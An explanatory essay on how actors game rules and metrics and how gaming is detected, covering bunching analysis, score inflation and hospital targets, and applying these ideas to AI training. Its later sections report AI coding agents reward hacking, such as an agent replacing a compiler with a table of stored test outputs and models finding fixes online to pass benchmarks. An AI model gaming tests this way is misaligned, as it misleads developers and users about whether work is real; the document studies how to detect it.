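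But actors can also game a standard, by influencing what it ends up requiring. In *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) imagine a regulator that tells banks to take due care, then looks at how much capital they hold before deciding how much is enough. Suppose extra capital is worth 10 to the public, and raising it costs a bank 6 now or 11 later. A rule set in advance would make the bank raise it now. Under the standard, a single large bank can hold too little and wait. By the time the regulator looks, the extra capital would cost more than it is worth, so the regulator doesn't demand it.

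A small bank among many can't rely on this, because its choice hardly affects what the regulator decides. Standards therefore work better when no actor is large, when late corrections are cheap, and when the regulator is unsure what compliance costs. Only a few companies train the largest AI models, so if a law required them to take "reasonable" precautions, their own habits could largely determine what counted as reasonable.

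Fixed rules have other advantages. People and firms can plan with fixed rules in mind. Discretion makes planning harder, as Nvidia found when it designed the H20 to fit the published limits and then learned that it needed a licence anyway. Under a fixed rule, two hospitals with the same record get the same result, and officials have fewer chances to reward friends or punish critics. Officials who want to report good figures also have less freedom to overlook gaming. A common compromise keeps the fixed rule and adds a standard for abusive cases, as Britain does with its anti-abuse rule, so that only people with contrived schemes face much uncertainty.

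### Announced and unannounced tests

Even with a fixed rule, the rule-maker can choose whether to announce what it will check. Lazear (2006) considers this choice for school tests in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*. Suppose a course has ten topics, the examiner tests two of them, and passing a tested topic is worth 10 units of effort to a student. If the examiner announces the two topics, a student who can learn a topic with less than 10 units of effort will learn those two and ignore the rest. If the examiner doesn't announce them, each topic has a one-in-five chance of being on the test, so learning it is worth 2 units on average. A student who needs 1 unit per topic then learns all ten, while a student who needs 3 learns none.

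If all topics matter equally, the unannounced test produces more total learning when more than a fifth of the class belongs to the group that finds learning easier. Lazear concludes that students who find learning hard need to know exactly what the test requires, while a less specific standard works better for more able students. The examiner could also get both groups to learn everything by testing four topics, which raises the expected value of learning each one to 4, but this means more marking.

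The same reasoning applies to police who want to deter speeding. A few patrol cars spread over every road may deter nobody, but drivers slow down where they know the police are waiting. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) show in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional periods of intense surveillance.

Auditors could try something similar. Suppose ambulance trusts falsify their response times unless the chance of an audit that month is at least 20%, and the auditors can check only 10% of trusts a month on average. Auditing 10% every month deters none of them. If the auditors instead check 20% in half the months, picked at random and announced as each month begins, they stop the falsification in those months.

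### Hiding how much each result counts

A rule-maker can also publish its measures but not their weights. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't tell what the examination would cover. Ederer and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out when the benefits of such secrecy outweigh its drawbacks. In their model, a worker has two tasks, and only he knows which is easier for him. His employer wants a balance of both. If the worker knows how his pay depends on each task, he puts too much effort into the easier one.

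Suppose the employer will pay £3 an hour for one task and £1 for the other, and tosses a coin to decide which is which but hides the result until the work is done. A worker who spends 100 hours on one task earns either £300 or £100, while one who splits the time equally is certain to earn £200. Both choices average £200, so a worker who dislikes risk has a reason to balance the tasks, but one who doesn't mind risk will still do whichever is easier.

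The employer may have to pay more to make up for the uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues prove that for every scheme with hidden weights, some open scheme produces the same total effort with less risk, so hiding the weights is worthwhile only if the employer cares enough about balanced effort. Hidden weights fail if the worker barely minds risk, or if the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier. They work well when the worker only slightly prefers one task, because a little uncertainty is then enough to balance his effort.

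Law-school rankings show why a rule-maker might want to hide the weights in a formula. The magazine U.S. News published its formula, and there is evidence that schools cut full-time enrolment to raise median entrance scores and created jobs for their own graduates to raise employment figures. In 2010 the magazine signalled that it would no longer be completely open about key details.

Secret criteria tend to leak, though. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) notes that outsiders can often work out a rule by watching whom it accepts. Secrecy is also unfair to people without connections, because insiders know how the system works (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018, *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*). Sometimes the law forbids secrecy too. European data protection law, for example, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic"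 of automated decisions.

These objections are weaker against a random draw. An examiner can publish all ten topics and the chance of each, and until the draw there is nothing to leak. Luck still matters, because two students who have each learned five topics may get different marks.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya that measured how much predictions worsen when people know the formula behind them. A phone app guessed participants' characteristics from how they used their phones, and some could earn up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Revealing the formula reduced the predictive performance of standard methods by an average of 23%. A method that allowed for how easily people could fake each behaviour lost only about 8%. Participants found outgoing messages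 easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and the average length of their calls easier to manipulate than the variation in length. Borrowers with a large loan at stake might try harder, so revealing the formula could worsen a real lender's predictions more.

### Giving a measure less weight

Björkegren's method gives less weight to behaviour that is easy to fake. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, explain why a decision-maker should give a manipulable score less weight than its past accuracy suggests.

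In their model, each person has a natural score η, the one they would get if nothing depended on it. The decision-maker wants to estimate η but sees only the inflated score

*x* = η + βγ,

where γ is the person's gaming ability and β is the weight that the decision gives the score. The estimate is β*x* plus a constant. Suppose η and γ are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. With the best constant, the average squared error is

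(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences between people, and the second is the error from differences in gaming.

| How the decision-maker chooses the weight | Weight β | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Minimises the error, allowing for gaming | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Refits the formula to new data until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
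| Uses the weight that fitted before anyone gamed the score | 1 | 1.00 |

In this example, someone who trusts the score's past accuracy does as badly as someone who ignores the score. Refitting the formula removes most of the error, but a weight slightly below 0.68 is better still, because it uses the existing data almost as well and weakens the incentive to game.

Subtracting the inflation, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's simplest case, wouldn't work here, because the score alone doesn't reveal who inflated it more.

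The lower weight is hard to maintain. Once the decision-maker adopts 0.59, gaming declines, and 0.74 would fit the new data better. Raising the weight would increase gaming again. A bank may also be unable to keep the lower weight while its competitors make full use of credit scores. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government could intervene in such a market.

The advice assumes that inflating the score is pure gaming and that the decision-maker cares only about η. An employer may also value the ability to raise a score because it predicts good work on later tasks. If that matters enough, the advice can reverse. The best weight can exceed 1 if there is little manipulation and the worst actors do most of it. For example, on a shopping site where poor sellers buy a few fake reviews, the ratings understate the real differences between sellers.

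The model covers only rules in which the decision changes steadily with the score. A trigger is the opposite of the kind of rule the model supports, because near the limit a tiny change in the score can change the whole decision. When the reward rises gradually, people gain less from slightly inflating their score.

### When a change in the score is a real improvement

Hardt and colleagues treat gaming as a game between two players, a setting now known as strategic classification. The first player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people and wants to accept those who deserved it on their original features. The second sees the rule, can spend money or effort to change the features it uses, and wants to be accepted without spending too much.

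Their example is a school that admits children by the number of books at home, because this number predicts success. Suppose the school should admit children from homes with at least 100 books, a book costs £10, and a place is worth £500 to any parent. Parents will buy up to 49 books to get a place. If the school requires 149 books, a family with 100 will buy 49 more, but a family with 99 would have to spend £500, the full value of the place, so it won't. The school admits the right children, but many deserving families have bought books that nobody reads. If a place is worth more to rich parents, the school also makes mistakes about whom to admit.

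Hardt and colleagues give efficient ways to find good rules when costs have a simple structure, as they do with books. In tests on review spam from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard one even when there was little gaming. With more general costs, no efficient method can reliably get close to the best rule unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a rule that no small change would improve can be similarly hard.

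Kleinberg and Raghavan object that some of these changes, such as studying harder for a test, are improvements the rule-maker should encourage. In their main example, a teacher grades a test and homework, and a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to only one. If only the test counts, cheating adds more points than studying. If the two marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 4 points in total and an hour of cheating or copying adds 3, so the student studies.

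This doesn't work if an hour of studying adds only 1 point to each mark. The student could then get the same marks by dividing 40 minutes between cheating and copying. No grading scheme that is based on these two marks and rewards higher ones will make studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any such scheme can encourage a given mix of effort, a simple weighted sum can too. They assume that students know how effort turns into marks, while *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) also considers people who don't fully understand the rule.

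The right weight for a score therefore depends on how people raise that score. If students mostly cheat on a test, giving it less weight makes its scores more accurate, but if they mostly study for it, less weight means they learn less.

### The same choices in AI training

**Several graders.** The homework example suggests scoring an AI system with several graders, chosen so that honest work satisfies all of them but fooling each one takes a different trick. A developer could test a coding agent's program and also have another model read the code. A working program satisfies both graders, while a list of memorised answers should pass only the tests. If the developer adds the two scores, the list still beats an honest failure on tasks the agent can't yet solve. Requiring both graders to approve removes that advantage, unless the same trick fools both, which is more likely if they are versions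 of the same model.

**Hidden tests.** A student can't learn which topics are on an unannounced test until taking it, but an AI system may take the same test thousands of times in training. Each score carries some information, so together the scores can reveal what a fixed set of hidden tests checks. For the earlier task of counting days between dates, the developer can draw new pairs of dates for every attempt, which makes a memorised list useless. This requires a reliable way to compute the right answers. As with Lazear's discouraged student, hidden tests can also be too demanding. If every attempt scores zero, training has nothing to reinforce, and the developer needs easier tasks or partial credit.

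**Written principles.** A developer can set a standard by writing broad principles and having a model judge each answer against them. Using a model removes much of the cost that Kaplow identified in applying standards. But a judge model that never changes will probably keep rewarding a new trick, whereas a court can reconsider its approach. Whatever the model reliably approves of then works like an unwritten fixed rule. To keep the flexibility of a standard, people need to review some of the model's judgments and correct it during training.

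Some methods that work on people fail on AI systems because they rely on motives that training doesn't produce. Hiding the weights on two tasks leads a worker to balance effort between them because the worker dislikes risk, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average score. Switching at random between weights of 3 and 1 and weights of 1 and 3 therefore gives the system the same incentive, on average, as giving both tasks a weight of 2. A developer who wants balance can instead base the reward on the lower of the two tasks' grades.

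Reducing a reward also affects people and AI systems differently. Gaming takes people effort, so a smaller reward makes less of it worthwhile. For an AI system in training, gaming usually takes no extra effort. In the earlier model with two strategies, halving every score would only double the time the shortcut takes to spread. Lowering a measure's weight helps only if something else then counts for more, such as a second grader or a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

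AI systems can respond to information about a grader as people do, and o3 did so in Højmark's experiment after training on documents about what its grader rewarded. A developer who publishes a grader's details may therefore announce the test to any later model trained on the text.

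## Detecting gaming in the distribution of results

A fixed trigger makes gaming easier, but the rule-maker also knows where to look for it. Inspectors of England's ambulance services looked for gaming around the eight-minute target. Economists call an excess of cases on the favourable side of a trigger "bunching" and have worked out how to measure it.

### Measuring the excess

1. Sort the cases into narrow bands of the measure and count each band. No band should straddle the trigger.
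2. Choose a window around the trigger, wide enough to include every case that someone may have moved.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the bands outside the window and extend it across the window. This gives the counts to expect if there were no trigger.
4. Compare the observed and expected counts on each side of the trigger.

The figures below are invented. They show how long patients spent in an emergency department with a four-hour (240-minute) target, and cover stays of 200 to 300 minutes.

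| Minutes in the department | Observed patients | Expected patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 161–180 | 460 | 460 | outside the window |
| 181–200 | 420 | 420 | outside the window |
| 201–220 | 400 | 380 | +20 |
| 221–240 | 700 | 340 | +360 |
| 241–260 | 90 | 300 | −210 |
| 261–280 | 150 | 260 | −110 |
| 281–300 | 160 | 220 | −60 |
| 301–320 | 180 | 180 | outside the window |
| 321–340 | 140 | 140 | outside the window |

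Outside the window, the counts fit a straight line that falls by 40 per band, so the expected counts inside the window come from extending that line. There are 380 more patients than expected before the limit and 380 fewer after it. The two numbers should roughly match if the target only moved patients from one side to the other. The target seems to have moved 380 of the 780 patients who would otherwise have left in the hour after the limit, by an average of about 33 minutes each. Averaged over all 1,500 patients in the window, that is a saving of about 8 minutes per patient.

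The World Bank's *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, a beginner's guide to the method, sets out its two assumptions. The first is that cases move in only one direction and stay within the window. The second, which is stronger, is that the counts would have followed a smooth curve without the trigger. Without such an assumption, one needs further evidence to work out how many people moved, a point for which the guide cites *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, 2017). Suppose doctors routinely repeated a blood test after three and a half hours and sent patients home when the result came back. Many patients would then leave just before four hours even without a target, and the method would wrongly count them as moved.

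Analysts usually repeat the calculation with different windows and curves to see whether the answer changes. It also helps to look for bunching at round numbers that have no trigger, such as three or five hours, because staff may be rounding the times. If the trigger moves and the bunching moves with it, as it did for Japan's carmakers, a natural bump is an unlikely explanation.

### Testing for a jump at the trigger

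McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, asks a narrower question, which is whether the density of cases (how closely they are packed along the measure) jumps exactly at the trigger. His test first counts cases in very narrow bands. It then fits a smooth line to the counts on each side separately, giving most weight to the bands nearest the trigger, and compares the heights at which the two lines reach it. If those heights are *f*₋ just below and *f*₊ just above, the jump is

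θ = log *f*₊ − log *f*₋,

with a standard error of about

√[4.8 × (1/*N*₊ + 1/*N*₋)].

Here *N*₊ and *N*₋ are roughly the numbers of cases in the range used on each side. McCrary writes each as the total number of cases times the width of the range times the density on that side. If there is no real jump, θ will be more than about two standard errors from zero only 5% of the time.

A rough calculation with the invented patients compares the 700 just before the limit with the 90 just after. This gives a θ of log(90/700), or −2.05, with a standard error of 0.25. The jump is more than eight standard errors from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

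When McCrary tried the test on simulated data with no jump, it gave false alarms about 4% to 7% of the time with only 1,000 cases, close to the intended 5%. *Manipulation testing based on density discontinuity* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, 2018) provides software for a newer version that needs no bands. The paper also points to a separate test for measures with discrete values, such as a firm's number of employees.

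The density test is better when the only question is whether there is a jump at the trigger, because it depends less on the shape of the curve far from it. Measuring bunching is better when the excess is spread over a range, or when the rule-maker needs to know how many cases moved. The density test can miss gaming that goes in both directions. In an example from McCrary, teachers mark some pupils down to send them to summer school and mark others up to keep them out of it. If the two groups are the same size, the density has no jump.

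A jump doesn't have to mean cheating, either. McCrary found no jump at 50% in elections to the US House of Representatives, but a clear one in House members' votes on bills, where the results cluster just above 50% without any miscounting. Members can make deals over votes because each can see how the others voted, and the bills most likely to reach a vote are those that their backers expect to pass narrowly.

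### The spike at four hours

The best-studied case of bunching around a hospital target involves the four-hour limit in English emergency departments. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) studied the limit using records of 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The target then required departments to deal with 95% of patients within four hours. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed it in a given week owed about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient.

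The researchers found a sharp spike in patients leaving the department just before four hours. They grouped the times into ten-minute bands and studied a window from 180 to 400 minutes. They chose the lower end by eye and the upper end so that the excess of patients before the limit matched the shortfall after it. They estimate that the target cut time in the department by 21 minutes, or 8%, for patients in the window, and by an average of 59 minutes for those it moved from after the limit to before it.

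They then compared the patients' outcomes. This is harder than counting patients, because those who take longer also tend to be sicker, so moving some of them across the limit changes the mix on each side. Suppose that 70% of the patients who leave in the last hour before the limit would have left then anyway, and 2.5% of them die within 30 days. Without the target, the other 30% would have left later, and 3.5% of them would have died. If the target has no effect on health, the death rate for the whole group should be 0.7 × 2.5% + 0.3 × 3.5%, or 2.8%. An observed rate of 2.4% would mean that the target had lowered the death rate by 0.4 percentage points.

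Those rates are invented, but the real estimate was also a fall of about 0.4 percentage points, or 14% of expected deaths within 30 days. Gruber and colleagues report the same 21 minutes and 14% in the version they published in 2023.

The target also led doctors to admit more patients to wards. The chance of admission rose by 4.6 percentage points, about an eighth of its expected level, but the researchers found no significant rise in the number of procedures or in days spent in hospital. They concluded that these admissions were largely placeholders to stop the clock. This is gaming, and it raised the government's inpatient payments to hospitals by about 5%. The spike therefore reflects both placeholder admissions and faster care that probably saved lives.

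One objection to the mortality result is that doctors may have hurried the patients most likely to survive, which would make the target look better than it was. Gruber and colleagues tested this using facts that the target couldn't change. The hurried patients were no different in age or in how many came by ambulance, and their predicted risk of death was about what random selection would produce. They did have slightly worse medical histories, but that would make the estimated benefit too small. Doctors also had little opportunity to choose, because a typical department had only three or four patients approaching the limit in any hour.

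Staff may instead have falsified the times. If they often replaced late times with one such as 239 minutes, too many recorded times would end in 9. The researchers checked the last digits and estimated that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of records. This check wouldn't catch someone who subtracted exactly ten minutes from each late time, but false times alone can't explain why admissions rose and deaths fell. Hospitals that could freely change their records also wouldn't have paid so many fines. In 2011–12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points.

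A bigger problem is that the hospital clock started only when a patient entered the department. If hospitals held ambulances outside, the records leave out that part of the wait, and waiting times fell by less than the records show.

The reason deaths fell is also uncertain. Among 36 groups of diagnoses, those with larger cuts in waiting had larger falls in deaths, but those with larger rises in admissions did not. This suggests that shorter waits, rather than more admissions, reduced deaths. However, an article about the study on the economics site VoxEU says this part of the evidence isn't causal. In this analysis, the 2019 draft also multiplies 0.001 percentage points per minute by 19 minutes and gets 2.2 points instead of about 0.02, so the direction of the relationship is more trustworthy than its size.

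The study compares hospitals under the four-hour limit with the same hospitals, staff and computer systems without it. The target had also changed staffing and equipment, so the study can't measure what the whole policy achieved. The benefit was smaller over a longer period, with about 3% fewer deaths within a year. Even so, there is fairly strong evidence that the response was not all gaming, which someone who saw only the spike might have missed.

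### French firms with 49 employees

French companies take on several legal duties when they reach 50 employees, including some on profit-sharing, accounting and consulting staff. *Do firms under-report their workforce*, a summary from the French policy institute IPP, reports that far more firms declare 49 employees than 50 in their tax returns.

One reading is that firms stay small to avoid the duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, fitted an economic model to French firms from 1995 to 2007. They estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. On this reading, firms in the spike would employ more people if the duties didn't exist.

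The other reading is that many of the jobs exist but the firms don't declare them. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) found that a large proportion of employers manipulate the size they declare for tax, which produces the distribution's peculiar shape. Under-declaring can let firms escape their duties, and the penalties for it are weak. The accompanying policy brief, *Les entreprises sous-déclarent-elles leur effectif* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022), adds that whether firms obey the law depends on how many employees they declare rather than how many they have.

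The two readings lead to very different estimates of the harm. Suppose the limit causes 100 extra firms to report 49 employees, and each would have had 55 without it. If they all really employ 49, 600 jobs are lost. If 70 of them secretly employ 55, only 180 jobs are lost, but 3,850 people work for firms that are evading their duties. A government might raise the limit if it believed the first account, but would do better to check the declarations if it believed the second.

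Askenazy and colleagues also followed firms over time and compared those above and below the limit. The results suggest that the limit may have only small effects on firms' performance or growth, so its cost may be smaller than studies that assume full compliance have found. This weakens the first reading but doesn't rule it out, since some firms may still avoid hiring a fiftieth person.

The French data also show a limitation of the bunching method. Askenazy and colleagues note that the number of firms drops after 50 and stays lower at larger sizes. If the limit caused that lasting drop, a curve fitted to firms well above it will give a wrong estimate of the distribution without the limit.

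### Separating false reports from real changes

Investigators need a pattern that honest behaviour would be unlikely to produce to tell false reports from real changes. Two studies found such patterns, one in Chinese pollution figures and the other in American school tests.

China called a day a "blue sky" day if a city's air pollution index was 100 or lower. According to *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, starting in 2003 a city needed at least 80% blue-sky days in a year, among other criteria, to win a national environmental award. The requirement rose to 85% in 2007. Cities reported their own figures, so an official whose city had 290 blue-sky days out of 365 could reach 80% by changing two readings from 102 to 99.

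Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, tested daily figures from 2001 to 2010 for a jump at the blue-sky line. About half of the cities had a suspicious jump in their readings of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across). A city could in principle have caused this honestly by closing factories on borderline days, although the weather would make it hard to keep pollution just below the line. Ghanem and Zhang therefore also compared similar days, and found that suspicious readings were more common when manipulation was hardest to detect. False reporting would explain that pattern, and there is no obvious reason why honest factory closures would produce it.

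Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution Data*, estimated how many reported blue-sky days were false in each of 111 cities. For Beijing, the estimate was between 4% and 16.8% each year, or 10 to 42 days in a year with 250 reported blue-sky days. The wide range suggests that the method is better for detecting manipulation than for measuring its extent.

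The school study did not need a trigger. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for classrooms in Chicago where teachers or administrators had altered pupils' answers on standardised tests. They combined two indicators:

- **Unexpected changes in scores.** If a teacher corrects the answers, the class may make a large gain that year and lose much of it the next, because the pupils haven't learned the material.
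- **Suspicious patterns of answers.** A teacher who fills in the same block of answers for many pupils leaves them with identical strings, sometimes including hard questions that they would probably have got wrong.

Either can happen innocently. A very good teacher can produce a large gain, and a class that has just studied one topic may give similar answers to questions about it. But an honest class is much less likely to show both. If each indicator flagged 5% of honest classrooms and the two were unrelated, both would flag only 0.25% of them. A much larger share of classrooms flagged by both would suggest cheating.

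Jacob and Levitt estimate that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. NBER's summary of their research, *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, gives 3–5%. Their estimate is a minimum because it covers only serious cases, and a careful teacher who changed a few scattered answers would be hard to catch this way. Jacob and Levitt also found that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

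Chicago's school authorities later retested about 120 classrooms under close supervision. The retest included classrooms that the method had flagged, unflagged classrooms with large gains, and a random selection for comparison. Scores in the flagged classrooms fell sharply. Because Jacob and Levitt had made their predictions before the retest, this result supports their method much more strongly than a pattern found in old data and explained afterwards would.

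### Whether this could work for AI training compute

Measuring bunching requires many cases, a known trigger, and a good reason to think the distribution would be smooth without the trigger. The legal triggers for AI training compute are known exactly, but so few models are near any of them that the method is of little use for now.

Suppose six models have counts just below a trigger and two just above. In McCrary's test, θ is log(2/6), or −1.10, with a standard error of about 1.79, so the difference could easily be due to chance. His formula isn't designed for such small numbers, but a simpler calculation leads to the same conclusion. If each of the eight models were equally likely to be on either side, six or more would be below the trigger about 14% of the time. With the same three-to-one ratio, McCrary's test would need roughly 63 models just below and 21 just above to give a clear result.

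Regulators could wait for more models, or combine several years of data. They would still need accurate operation counts for models on both sides of the trigger, but a developer whose model is below it may have no duty to report the count. An outside estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two can't distinguish 9 × 10²⁴ operations from 1.1 × 10²⁵, which are on opposite sides of the European trigger.

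The third requirement would still be a problem, because there is little reason to expect a smooth distribution. A few companies choose the size of most large training runs, and several of them may choose similar sizes because they have similar chips and budgets. New methods can also lower the compute a model needs, as they apparently did for GPT-5, and this could produce a cluster below a trigger by coincidence. A cluster that appeared only after a law was passed, and moved when the trigger moved, would be better evidence of gaming, but with only a handful of models even that could be chance. A regulator who suspects that a developer has split a training run to stay below the trigger will learn more from the records of that run than from the distribution of all models.

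## Checking a score against a second measurement

Bunching can reveal gaming only around a trigger. When a score has no trigger, a rule-maker can check it against a second measure of the same thing, one the actor did not prepare for. Pupils who really read better should also do better on a reading test their teachers never saw, so if they improve only on the test used to judge their school, some of the gain probably came from preparing for that test. Education researchers call this score inflation.

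### Calculating the gap

The basic calculation is

inflation = gain on the rewarded measure − gain on the second measure.

Tests have different scales, so researchers first divide each gain by the standard deviation of the scores on that test. Suppose the average on a state test rises from 500 to 520, with a standard deviation of 50, while the average on a second test rises from 250 to 254, with a standard deviation of 40. The gains are 0.4 and 0.1 standard deviations, so the gap is 0.3, and three quarters of the improvement on the state test did not appear on the second test. If each gain has a standard error of 0.05 and the samples are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 0.07, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

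The gap is evidence of gaming only if three conditions roughly hold:

- Both measures cover the same content. If only the state test includes geometry, good geometry lessons will also produce a gap.
- The same kinds of people take both. A school can raise its average on one test by keeping its weakest pupils at home that day.
- People try about equally hard on both. Pupils may be careless on a test that doesn't count, but if they were just as careless in earlier years, this won't affect the gain much.

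Two scores from the same date can be compared directly only if the tests are equally hard. A small gap between them doesn't rule out gaming, because the same tricks may raise both scores if the tests are very similar.

### Two tests in Texas

In the 1990s, Texas pupils had to pass a state test, the TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the state also used the results in judging teachers and principals. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils across the country. Nobody's job or diploma depended on NAEP, and classroom teachers did not administer it.

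Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders gained 0.31 standard deviations in reading on the state test and 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained up to 0.49 on the state test, while pupils of colour as a group gained 0.15 on NAEP. The difference between black and white pupils' scores was shrinking on the state test but growing slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 it was about half as large on the state test as on NAEP.

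Some of the improvement was real, because fourth-graders gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations in maths on NAEP, well above the national gain. They gained much more on the state test. The maths comparison is weaker than the one for reading because the results cover different periods, 1992 to 1996 for NAEP and 1994 to 1998 for the state test.

The three conditions held only in part. Klein and colleagues asked how different reading and maths could be in Texas from elsewhere, but did not compare the content of the tests in detail. They argued that any lack of effort on NAEP should have stayed fairly constant. The population changed, as Texas excluded more pupils with disabilities and held more pupils back. This probably raised the NAEP average, so the NAEP gains may themselves be too high.

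Klein and colleagues thought narrow test preparation was a plausible explanation, but said they did not know the cause. Texas published the questions after each test, and the next year's questions were very similar. Klein and colleagues also cited 1991 and 1998 studies by Daniel Koretz and others as evidence that high-stakes tests can narrow teaching and distort scores, and reported that researchers had found score inflation in several other places.

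They had first become suspicious after giving three other tests to about 2,000 pupils at 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others, with correlations between school averages of 0.71 to 0.88. But the correlations between these averages and the schools' TAAS averages were close to zero. This could happen if some schools prepared for the state test much more than others. The evidence is weak, though, because the schools were all from one part of the state, and with only 20 of them, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true one of more than 0.4.

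An earlier team at RAND, the research organisation where Klein worked, had praised Texas's NAEP results. That team compared states after allowing for pupils' backgrounds, and Texas could do well on that comparison even if most of the gain on the state's own test was inflated. The two papers' findings are therefore compatible, though Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the second, which appeared two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, as seemingly contradicting the first.

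Klein and colleagues recommended occasionally giving an outside test, which they call audit testing. But if a state began to punish schools for a large gap between regular and audit scores, teachers would have a reason to prepare for the audit test too.

### Visible and held-out tests for coding agents

An AI developer can make the same comparison during training. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how one of the company's models jumped 20% over a weekend on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, reaching about 64%. That score would have put it first in the public ranking, ahead of much larger models. Its results on other benchmarks didn't jump in the same way, so the staff suspected reward hacking, looked for an exploit and found one.

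A user who receives a finished program usually has no earlier score to compare it with. One alternative is to use held-out tests, which cover the same task but which the agent neither saw nor was rewarded on. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 30 large programming tasks, from a simple file reader to an operating system kernel. Each agent received a written description and a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. The held-out tests combined those features as a real user might. The paper defines the reward hacking gap as the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of held-out tests passed.

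| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler made from stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Database whose features didn't work together | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler, built outside the benchmark | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |
| Genuine compiler from the same run as the stored answers | 53% | 43% | 10 |

A compiler turns a program's text into instructions that a computer can run. In the first case, the agent wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved the results in a 2,900-line table. The software that chose between versions kept the table because it passed more visible tests.

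The database is harder to classify. Each command worked separately, but a query that combined several of them failed. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this failure deliberate, and they found deliberate exploits to be rare. They still count the whole gap between visible and held-out scores as reward hacking, because the description required the features to work together. But tests of combined features are harder, so an honest programmer of limited ability would also pass more of the visible tests than the held-out ones. The gap therefore shows how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality, and gaming accounts for only some of it.

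A program can score lower on held-out tests than on visible ones even if nobody gamed the visible tests. Claude's C Compiler, which the AI model Claude wrote under human supervision, had a gap of 14.5 points. Claude used a different set of tests to develop it, so the gap can't come from gaming the visible ones. Nearly all of the gap arose because the compiler accepted faulty programs it should have rejected. Half of the held-out tests came from the collection used to develop the compiler, which probably made the gap smaller. Agents working on the same task had a median gap of 55 points. That seems too large to explain by the choice of tests alone, but a weaker programmer might have a much larger gap than Claude did without gaming the tests.

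The gap tended to be larger for longer programs. Its 90th percentile, the value that only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, however. Less capable models also had larger gaps, even though nearly all models passed almost all the visible tests. Differences in skill could produce this pattern even if the models were equally willing to cheat.

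The researchers then added combined-feature tests to the visible set. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work but previously had no reward for it. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. Better visible tests therefore help with some tasks but don't replace held-out tests.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found that 14 of 49 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified had tests so weak that an incorrect program could pass. To control for difficulty, it compared these tasks with others that people had rated equally difficult. Across 134 sets of results from AI models, pass rates were about 14 percentage points higher on the weakly tested tasks. Some of that difference could come from honest but wrong answers that the weak tests let through, rather than from gaming. The margin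 of error, about 2 points either way, also understates the uncertainty because the models faced the same tasks. If those 14 happened to be easier than people thought, all the results would share the error.

### Repeating a test without access to the answers

Another way to keep the difficulty the same is to repeat the test with the suspected shortcut blocked. Cursor, which sells coding tools and has its own coding model, did this in June 2026 with SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are real bugs that programmers have already fixed. An agent may be able to find the fix online or in the project's saved history, so Cursor removed that history and blocked nearly all internet access. Jain reports the results in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*.

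| Model | Ordinary conditions | Answers sealed off | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |

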